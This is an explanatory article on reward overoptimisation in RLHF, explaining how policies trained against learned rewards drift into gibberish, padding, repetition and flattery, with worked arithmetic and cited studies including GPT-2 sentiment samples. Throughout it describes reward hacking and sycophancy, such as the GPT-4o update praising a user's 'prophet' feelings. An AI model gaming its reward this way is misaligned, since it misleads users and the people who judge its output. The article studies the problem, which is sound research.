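# How language models trained on human feedback learn to write nonsense that the reward model rates highly

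## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer what it writes. This training needs millions of judgements, far more than people can supply, so developers first train a second model to predict which of two texts a person would choose. They then adjust the language model to raise the score the second model gives its writing. Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, and it became widely known at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT.

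The score is only a prediction of human opinion, so it can be wrong. If training goes on long enough, the language model may settle on text that scores very well but that people would reject. This text is often readable but padded or flattering. Sometimes it is barely language, with high-scoring words and phrases strung together without recoverable meaning.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

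A language model is a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. For real responses these products are tiny, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead (log 0.01 is about −4.6). Reinforcement learning researchers call a distribution over possible actions a "policy", and they use the same word for the language model under training. A good language model gives word salad a very low but nonzero probability, which training can raise.

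### From comparisons to a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and set out the method in three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. Labelers read a post and two summaries of it and pick the better one.
2. Fit a reward model, a network that gives a response a single number, so that its numbers agree with the labelers' choices.
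3. Train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Before training a language model against a learned reward, developers usually train it to imitate good example answers. The policy, which is the model trained against the reward, starts as a copy of the resulting model. Developers keep a second copy, the reference model, unchanged as the standard for ordinary text.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used comparisons rather than numerical grades because people in early experiments struggled to grade consistently. But comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon's team used pairs and trained its labelers closely, and its labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the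 time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt x and a complete response y. Write that number r(x, y). For each comparison, Stiennon and colleagues minimise this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer the first response. Suppose a labeler preferred summary A to summary B, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, which raises A's score relative to B's. Once A's score is 3 higher than B's, the loss is 0.05 and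 can't fall much further.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1 and the loss at 0.31. Only differences in scores matter, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Stiennon's team shifted its scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The loss also covers only responses that somebody compared. The reward model will still output a number for any string, including one that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the text in its training comparisons. Labels affect that number only indirectly, through weights fitted to other texts.

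### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model, called best-of-n, involves no further training. A program draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Every response comes from the unmodified language model, so best-of-n can select gibberish only if that model produces it. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

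Policy-gradient methods change the model itself. The one in the early OpenAI work was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, and in outline it is a loop. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm works out which responses did better than expected and which did worse, then shifts the weights slightly so that the better ones become more probable and the worse ones less. If four responses to a prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the expected score is 1, the update pushes the first up and the last down and leaves the middle two about where they were. ("Proximal" refers to a limit on how far a single update can move the probabilities. PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected score; a popular later variant, GRPO, uses the average of a group of responses to the same prompt.)

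Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses per run. For their style tasks, they used batches of 1,024, so the loop ran roughly two thousand times. Each batch comes from the policy that the previous batch produced, so the changes compound. A phrase that raised the score a little in one batch appears more often in the next and is rewarded again. The reward model gives one score for the whole response, so the score doesn't show which words raised it. After two thousand batches, the policy can produce text that the initial policy would almost never have produced, and the loop has no check on whether that text makes sense beyond whatever the score captures.

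### The charge for leaving ordinary text

Developers therefore measure how far the policy has moved, and charge for it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, it is

KL(π, ρ) = the average of log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. The divergence becomes large when the policy often writes something that is very improbable under the reference model, but it increases only slightly when the policy rarely writes something that the reference model often writes.

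Keeping the best of n drafts makes any given response at most n times as likely as before, so best-of-16 gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most log 16, or 2.8 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Lambert reports that PPO typically produces a much larger divergence.

To apply the charge, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the plain reward r with a penalised one:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

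The penalty is β times the log-ratio, so a larger β penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily. Suppose a good, ordinary answer scores 2 and has a log-ratio of 4, meaning the policy now makes it about 55 times as likely as the reference model does. A string of gibberish scores 5, but its log-ratio is 60. At β = 0.1, the ordinary answer's score after the penalty is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and the gibberish's is 5 − 6 = −1. At β = 0.02, the ordinary answer gets 1.92 and the gibberish gets 3.8, so training favors the gibberish. The two are equal at a β of about 0.054. Whether the penalty protects against nonsense depends on β and on how badly the reward model overrates the nonsense, and nobody knows the size of that error in advance.

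In some runs, the OpenAI team adjusted β during training. They chose a target divergence, such as 8 nats, and a controller raised or lowered β by up to 2% at each step to keep the policy's divergence at that target.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. First, it preserves variety, because a policy is penalized for putting all its probability on a single response. Second, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. The third purpose applied only to their style tasks, where GPT-2 had to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. Labelers judged the style, and Ziegler and colleagues "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality". The penalty was therefore part of the task definition, and without it GPT-2 wrote gibberish. Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers judged summaries as a whole, list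 only the first two purposes.

Another way to keep the scores valid is to keep asking people for comparisons during training. In some runs, Ziegler's team gathered fresh comparisons on the policy's latest writing and refitted the reward model 19 times. For summarising Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed set of comparisons. For the style tasks, the fresh comparisons made no real difference.

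### Who does the scoring in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers mostly replace the learned reward with a check of whether the answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. They still use a learned reward where no such check exists, as in open-ended chat and writing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF in a separate stage after training on checkable tasks. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes mixing the two in one run and then training a specialist chat model mainly by RLHF. The final model learns to imitate that specialist.

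The scorer has changed more than the training loop. In many current systems it is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Other developers prompt a general language model, with no special training for grading, to grade the text. This is called a language-model judge. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number. It warns that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

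*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks. The language model being trained grades responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading too. The paper describes the resulting scores as highly robust. Lambert is less enthusiastic about generative judges in general, and observes that they have tended to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Whichever kind of grader is used, the policy still receives a number, and training moves it towards whatever raises that number.

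The KL penalty has become less common. Lambert finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but the rubric-judge experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) run without it. They do penalize length, with a response losing reward steadily once it passes 4,096 tokens. Developers evidently expect policies to pad their responses, since *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also builds a length penalty into its generative reward model.

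### Gibberish and readable exploits

Overoptimisation is training past the point at which a higher score still means better text. The term covers very different failures. Lambert lists nonsensical text, repetition, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters, as well as wordiness, needless apology and flattery. The first four are incoherent text, which is ungrammatical or impossible to understand. The last three are readable exploits, which are responses whose sentences are all fine but that score higher than they deserve.

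Length is the best-measured of the exploits that leave the text readable. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on three question-answering and dialogue datasets, then compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once length was held constant. On the dialogue set 27% remained, and on technical questions 53%. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and they may themselves favor longer responses.

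Still, a longer summary can be better because it can include more of the post. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people preferred their largest model's summaries to human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before the correction.

A padded answer also incurs little KL penalty, because its sentences are fairly probable under the reference model. Repetitive junk should incur a much larger one, as Singhal and colleagues suggest. When they tripled the strength of the penalty, average length fell from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but rose from 94 to 97 on the dialogue set. A penalty strong enough to keep a policy's output grammatical may do very little to reduce its padding.

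Flattery is similar. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that when a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert thinks preference data can reinforce this behavior when labelers favor a supportive tone over an accurate one. If so, the reward model predicts the labelers' choices fairly accurately, and the problem is the choices themselves. That explanation is hard to extend to gibberish. Hardly any labeler would pick gibberish over a plain sentence, so a reward model that scores it higher is predicting their choices incorrectly.

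## Why a string of approved fragments can outscore a sentence

A reward model can predict labelers' choices well on the responses they compared and still rate gibberish above good writing. Nearly all of those responses are fluent, so the comparisons give little information about how much bad grammar should lower a score. Local features such as cheerful words predict many of the choices, so they raise the score, and a policy can fit in far more of them when its output doesn't have to be grammatical.

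*The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024) is the script of a video for a general audience. It presents the reward model as a "Values Coach" and the reference model as a "Coherence Coach" that discourages gibberish. The language model learns to answer every prompt with "yes happily please kind thank for doggo apple helping pie". A scriptwriter invented that line, though OpenAI did publish real gibberish from GPT-2 in 2019. The line is still a fair sketch of the mechanism, as simple arithmetic shows.

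### A toy reward model

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each pleasant word and 0 for any other word. "The kind woman brought us a lovely cake" has eight words, two of them pleasant, so it scores 4. "Kind lovely happy wonderful love joy beautiful thanks" scores 16. To rank the sentence higher, the reward model would have to deduct more than 12 points from the string for not being a sentence.

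Without that deduction, the toy model wrongly predicts that only about six labelers in a million would choose the sentence, because a difference of 12 points gives σ(12) = 0.999994.

The advantage of a string of pleasant words over a sentence grows with length, because sentences need words like "the" and "brought" that earn nothing. If a quarter of the words in ordinary cheerful prose are pleasant, a passage of n words scores 0.5n, while n pleasant words in a row score 2n. The gap is 1.5n, or 12 points at eight words and 150 at a hundred. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote 24 tokens at a time, which would make the gap 36 points if every token were a word. Deducting a flat 20 points from the string would therefore be enough at eight words but not at 24.

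### What the comparisons leave open

Now give the toy model a grammar deduction and let training choose its size:

r = a × (number of pleasant words) − b × (number of grammatical errors)

A labeler compares two fluent sentences and picks the more cheerful one, which has three pleasant words to the other's two. Neither contains an error, so their scores differ by a, the reward for each pleasant word, whatever the value of b, the penalty for each error. With a = 2, the model predicts this choice with a probability of 0.88. The loss on this pair, and on every other pair of fluent sentences, is the same whether b is 0, 12, 50 or even −5, which would reward errors.

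Real comparisons contain some slips, which give the model some evidence about b. Suppose labelers mind a wrong verb ending about as much as the loss of one pleasant word, so training settles on b = 2. The penalty for the string of eight pleasant words then depends on how many errors the model counts in a text with no verb at all. The string ties with the sentence at 4 points if the model counts six errors, and wins easily if it counts only one. The training data doesn't determine the count, because no labeler ever judged such a string.

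The OpenAI style data came close to this situation. For the initial comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues sampled all four candidates from the same language model as continuations of the same passage, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes improbable words rarer. The candidates would have differed much more in mood and content than in fluency. The labelers' preferences also seem to have been easy to learn, since policies trained on 20,000 comparisons beat policies trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for sentiment and 53% for descriptiveness.

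One might object that a reward model starts out as a language model, which knows a great deal about grammar. It does, but that knowledge has to reach the score. GPT-2's last layers turn a text into a list of 1,280 numbers, called an embedding. Ziegler and colleagues computed the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that started at random values. Write h for the embedding and w for the weights, so that r = w · h. Each comparison then changes the weights by

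Δw = η × (1 − p) × (h_preferred − h_other)

where η is the step size and p is the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. (This is the gradient of the usual comparison loss, simplified to two candidates.) Suppose some direction in the embedding records whether a text is grammatical. Two fluent responses have nearly the same value along it, so the subtraction cancels it out, and its weight stays close to the random number it started with. In practice the earlier layers train too, which complicates the picture, but they train on the same comparisons and the same loss.

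When the comparison data don't determine how an answer should be scored, the score depends on the network the reward model started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings. One of each pair started from Meta's Llama 3.2 and the other from Google's Gemma 2. The researchers had the models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The difference was largest early in training, then narrowed until about a third of the way through, when it levelled off without disappearing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.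 In an exploratory test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

This is only indirect evidence about grammar, because a one-word answer to a question that asks for one word isn't gibberish. But it shows that comparisons of ordinary responses are slow to correct a reward model's scores on inputs missing from those comparisons. OpenAI's style tasks used 5,000 comparisons. A reward model may well inherit some preference for grammatical text from its starting network, but nobody chose the size of that preference, and there is little in the training to make it large enough to outweigh the score a string of approved fragments earns.

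### Surface features that happen to work

Rewarding cheerful words makes sense when the task is to write cheerfully, but general-purpose reward models also learn to reward less relevant features, such as the format of an answer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) examined the mathematics questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They found that the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, while the wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of reward models that had scored above 95% fell to as low as 73%.

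One study tested reward models with 28 kinds of edit, such as adding spaces around punctuation, introducing typing errors or paraphrasing. Most of the edits left the meaning or the ranking of the two responses unchanged. Even so, the accuracy of some of the ten leading reward models tested fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained for the study in the standard way fell from 94% to 78% on easy chat questions and from 87% to 66% on reasoning.

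Because the edits usually applied to both responses, these results don't measure how much a reward model deducts for bad form. They do show that a high score on ordinary comparisons can rest partly on features with little connection to quality. Wu and colleagues point to the small size of most preference datasets as one reason, and note that a policy will actively exploit whatever the reward model has overfitted to. (Some datasets are worse than small and actually favor bad text, which is a separate route to nonsense.)

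### How training finds the string

A policy starts out writing ordinary prose, so it has to get from there to a string of pleasant words by small steps. The simplest case is a policy that picks each word independently. The policy holds an adjustable number for each word, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. On average, policy-gradient training pushes a word's logit in proportion to

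(probability of the word) × (its points − the average points per word)

If pleasant words score 2 points, other words score 0, and a quarter of the words are pleasant, the average is 0.5 points. The push on a word is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. If "lovely" has a probability of 1%, its push is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. "Felicity" also scores 2 points, but at a probability of 0.01% its push is a hundred times smaller. "The", at 5%, gets a push of 0.05 × (−0.5) = −0.025. The most common function words, which hold sentences together, are among the first to disappear because they score below average and appear so often.

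Words that start out more common also tend to stay more common. Each push makes "lovely" more common, which makes the next push larger. As pleasant words replace the others, the average rises towards 2 and the pushes on all of them shrink, so "felicity" may never become as common as "lovely". Real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so in practice a whole phrase can spread.

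Whether training reinforces a rare word depends partly on luck. A batch of 1,024 responses of 24 tokens contains 24,576 tokens. A word with a probability of one in 100,000 appears in about one such batch in five, and the update raises its probability only if the rest of the response also scored well enough. Two runs that differ only in their random draws could therefore make different rare words common.

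Repetition also scores well. In the toy model, the eighth "lovely" adds as much to the score as the first, although a reader gets nothing from the word after the second use. Eight copies of one word score 16, the same as eight different pleasant words, and one word is easier to learn than eight. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert lists "repeating rare tokens that hit artifacts in RM training" as one way to game a reward model. His examples of what overoptimised chat models sound like include a reply that consists of the word "Javascript" over and over.

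The last step is for one string to serve every prompt. Suppose the score splits into two parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y)

Here c depends only on the prompt and s only on the response, so the response with the highest s scores highest for every prompt. It is also easy to learn, because every prompt in every batch pushes the policy towards it, while a reply that suits one prompt is reinforced only when that prompt or a similar one comes up. The comparison data do little to prevent this. Labelers compare responses that were all attempts at the same prompt, so the responses differ about as little in relevance as they do in grammar.

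Current reward models do use the prompt, at least in part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness. With the real prompts, reward models' average scores for each prompt's four responses correlated with the human averages at between 0.40 and 0.58. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction lowered the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the models' agreement with the human averages therefore depended on the prompt.

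But after the swap, responses to the same original prompt still received similar scores, even though the responses themselves were the reward model's only information about what they had in common. Part of the score evidently depends on the response alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also point out that the comparison loss does not constrain the c(x) part at all, since c(x) cancels whenever two responses share a prompt.

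### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The toy model assigns points to single words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measures the scores that real reward models assign to single tokens. It covers ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That was about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

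For the smallest model, built on Gemma 2, the average token scored −5.3. "LOVE" scored highest at 4.56, followed by "felicity" at 4.47. "Sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, was close behind. The answer should be a thing, so the noun "miracle" should have scored higher than the adjective "miraculous", but it scored slightly lower, at 3.859 against 3.875. On this pair, at least, the score depended almost entirely on the word's emotional content rather than its part of speech.

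A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. It gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code such as ".assertFalse", so reward models do penalize some things that aren't language. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence.

The ten models' rankings of unusual answers also differed. Christian and colleagues used the models to rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked in 1.8 million pairwise votes. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average agreement was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human voters. The second figure is rough, because the voters weren't a representative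 sample and their task was slightly different. But models with good results on the same benchmark can evidently still differ a lot elsewhere.

Longer answers have too many possible combinations of tokens to try them all, so the team used a search that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 9.05 when placed between pairs of asterisks, which many chat programs display as bold type. That was almost double the score of the bare word. When the team asked for the best thing ever without requesting a single word, one search reached 9.68 with a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another search started from a sensible reply, that the question is subjective and people have their own preferences, and reached 9.34 with a string that included "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss".

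Christian and colleagues note that "many of the optimal search results are not grammatical". The second search is more telling because it began with grammatical sentences, and searching for higher scores led away from them.

### Classifiers that ignore word order

If a scorer relies on which words are present, shuffling them should make little difference. Researchers have tested this for years on classifiers, which are close relatives of reward models. (One of OpenAI's 2019 rewards was simply a classifier's estimate of whether a text was a positive review.)

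In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT and similar language models. They took examples that each classifier had labeled correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence and ran the classifier again. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, between 75% and 90% of the answers stayed the same, where guessing would give 50%. For the sentiment of film reviews, 84% stayed the same. This rose to 91% when the researchers kept words in groups of three and shuffled the groups, which makes the text more like a string of fragments.

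A few words largely determined the classifier's decisions. Pham and colleagues took the reviews that the classifier labeled correctly in every shuffled version and identified the word that contributed most to each decision. Whenever a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was positive.

In the sixth task, the classifiers had to judge whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable. Their accuracy on shuffled sentences dropped to 51% because they marked almost everything as unacceptable. They were the same kinds of network as before, but their training data for this task included bad sentences labeled as bad.

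Pham and colleagues then tried to add that sensitivity to word order to the other tasks. They first trained a network to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, which it learned to do with about 95% accuracy, and then trained it on the usual task. For film reviews, the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 84% to 77%. Average accuracy on ordinary reviews slipped from 94.5% to 94.2%, so the network could use word order but gained no accuracy from it. A reward model trained on comparisons of fluent, cheerful text similarly has little to gain from attending to word order.

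*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) later narrowed the finding, arguing against the idea that language models can do without word order. It also describes an experiment in which scrambled sentences produced nearly the same response in the language network of people's brains as normal ones, as long as words that belonged together stayed close. When those words were scattered, the response fell to the level produced by a list of unconnected words.

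*When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) explains much of the insensitivity to word order by redundancy. "Cake the ate woman" has only one plausible reading, so its order adds little. The paper found that scrambling almost never changed sentiment predictions. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the order carried information, agreement with the original prediction fell to near chance. That suggests the toy model fits a reward for cheerfulness much better than a reward for sound argument.

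Newer models can extract much of the content of shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether language models could still find the answer when the words of a worked solution were out of order. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy with shuffled words was between 62% and 90%, depending on the setting. When random words replaced the originals, it was below 3%. A model that had only been pretrained, without instruction training, did about as well as its finished version. These results don't show that such a model would give shuffled text a high score if someone turned it into a reward model. It could recover the content and still penalize the disorder, but it would have to learn that penalty from the training data.

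### Where adding up words stops working

A real reward model scores the response as a whole rather than adding up points for each word, so a word's contribution depends on its surroundings. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead, negative words scored higher than positive ones. But a few answers did well on both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and, again, "sonder", which are single-word versions of a reply that suits every prompt.

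A reward model's score can also depend on whether an answer is true. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracked a reward model's score through several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The model, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was specially trained to give meaningful scores partway through a response. Plain "Rome" got the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score dipped during the first two words and jumped at the third. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be true. "Rome, GA", a city in Georgia, lost points. So did "Rome, also known as The City of Love", although a word like "Love" should raise the score if the model just added up points for each word.

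Extra pleasant words also bring smaller and smaller gains. For the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored about ten points more than the average token. If every pleasant word added that much, a dozen of them would score over 100, yet the best string of about that length in the published searches reached 9.68. The searches were limited and used a slightly different question, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

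Treating the reward as a sum of scores for fragments is a first approximation, and real reward models probably deduct something for most kinds of broken text. Nonsense can still win if the deduction is too small for some text that the policy can learn to produce. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10^112 continuations of 24 tokens, and 5,000 comparisons of four texts each cover at most 20,000 of them. Random strings of tokens generally score badly, so almost all of the other continuations are harmless, but training moves the policy towards the exceptions.

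## GPT-2 trained for positive sentiment, 2019

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues printed text from two GPT-2 policies trained without a KL penalty. The text is nonsense, but the model that scored it gave it a probability of nearly 1 of being positive. That model was a classifier of product reviews rather than a model of human comparisons, so the result is limited evidence about RLHF.

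### A review classifier as the reward

The team first trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so that its ordinary output was fiction. For the cheerful style task, the model then wrote 24-token continuations of excerpts that were 32 to 64 tokens long.

For a first test, the researchers wanted a reward that they knew exactly. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative. The classifier read the excerpt and the continuation together, and the reward was its log odds:

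r = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability that the classifier gave to "positive". The reward is 0 when p is 0.5, 2.2 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, and it has no maximum. If the reward had been p itself, a policy would have gained less than 0.01 by raising p from 0.99 to 0.9997. With log odds, the same increase adds 3.4, so the policy can still gain a lot from text that the classifier already considers positive.

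The team also used the classifier to simulate a human labeler who always chose the continuation with the higher score, and tested how many of these choices a reward model needed to learn from. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, a policy trained on the reward model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. Those runs included the KL penalty.

### The samples without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues then show what happened without it. They give two continuations for each of three excerpts. In the first excerpt, a woman thinks about how much a man has given her. In the second, a character called Palmer rolls her eyes at what somebody is wearing, and in the third, someone wonders whether a man might have missed an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are the same:

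"! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!"

The policy's average score was about +8.0. To convert that into a probability, reverse the log odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−8) = 0.9997

So the classifier gave odds of about 3,000 to 1 that such a text was a positive review. As with the strings of pleasant words in the toy model, one response worked for every prompt, and repeating words didn't spoil the score. The text given to the classifier included the exploding aircraft, but the policy still had no incentive to respond to it.

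The paper doesn't analyze why these words scored so well. One guess is that "easily" and "instantly" appear because they would fit a review of a gadget that works.

GPT-2 did not write good fiction before this training either. One of its continuations of the Palmer excerpt was "corset and corset and a blasted corset," although this was still English and about clothes.

Judged by the reward alone, this run would have looked like a success. *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (2024) describes the same difficulty in a similar GPT-2 sentiment task. After removing the penalty, the researchers could not rule out that the text had become more positive at the expense of its grammar or style.

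### Why more variety didn't help

One obvious fault of the first policy is that it writes the same thing every time. Reinforcement learning researchers have a standard remedy for that, the entropy bonus, and Ziegler's team tried it in the second run. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = the average of −log π(y|x) over responses y drawn from π

A policy that always writes the same string has an entropy of zero. The bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward, so the policy gets a higher reward for spreading its probability over many responses. The team aimed for an entropy of 30 nats, the entropy of a policy that chooses evenly among e^30, or about ten trillion, strings.

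The second policy's responses did vary. One was "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly", where "prisingly" is the end of "surprisingly". Another was "instantly initially overwhelmingly Chloe! Love this ride instantly instantly instantly tightly". All six samples contain "Love this ride instantly", and five contain "Liam". The policy seems to have learned a phrase that scored well and varied the words around it. Its average score was also about +8.0.

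The entropy bonus is in fact half of the KL penalty. Because a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + the average of log ρ(y|x)

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards text to which the reference model ρ assigns high probability. Only the second part favors ordinary English, and an entropy bonus includes only the first.

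The effect is easiest to see in the policy that training would reach if it could find the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues give that policy for the KL penalty, and the version for an entropy bonus of the same strength follows by removing ρ:

with the KL penalty: π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β)

with an entropy bonus only: π(y|x) is proportional to e^(r/β)

If a cheerful sentence and a piece of gibberish both score +8, but the reference model considers the sentence a billion times more probable, the best policy under the KL penalty writes the sentence a billion times as often. The best policy under the entropy bonus writes both equally often. There are vastly more ungrammatical strings than grammatical ones, so nonsense can easily make up most of the high-scoring strings even if only a tiny fraction of it scores well. In that case, rewarding variety mostly adds more kinds of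 nonsense to the output.

### The same classifier with the penalty

The paper also includes readable samples from a policy trained on the review classifier with the penalty in place. In one excerpt, Vikings push a woman to the floor at a man's feet, and one continuation begins "I love this. I love this whole room." Another excerpt is about the chairman of a board of supervisors, and one continuation ends "I love that story. You should read it again."

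These sentences read like customer reviews inserted into a novel. The classifier still pushed the policy towards the language of reviews, but the penalty kept the output grammatical. The reward came from the same kind of classifier in both cases, so the penalty is the most likely reason that only this policy wrote sentences.

Removing the penalty doesn't always produce gibberish. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports a sentiment experiment with no limit on the KL divergence, in which the model learned to write stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the context. Here too, the model answered every prompt the same way, but the text was readable. Perhaps stock praise scored so well that further changes would have added little reward.

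### Comparisons by people

For the main style experiments, Ziegler's team replaced the review classifier with reward models trained on 5,000 human choices. Labelers preferred the resulting policies to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

The team kept the KL penalty on and adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Those targets rule out a policy like the first one above. If a policy always writes the same string, its divergence is −log of the probability that the original GPT-2 gives that string. For a divergence of 10 nats, that probability would have to be e^−10, which means the original GPT-2 would write the string about once in every 22,000 attempts. Any string of 24 unrelated tokens is far less likely than that.

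The divergence can still exceed its target. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce these experiments. The reproduction closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks, but a small difference between two versions of Adam, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, made early updates much larger. In one sentiment run with the largest GPT-2, the divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers who still use the penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β.

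The team also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, to make the labelers' job easier. This cruder safeguard would have penalized the exact string above, but not gibberish with a full stop in that range.

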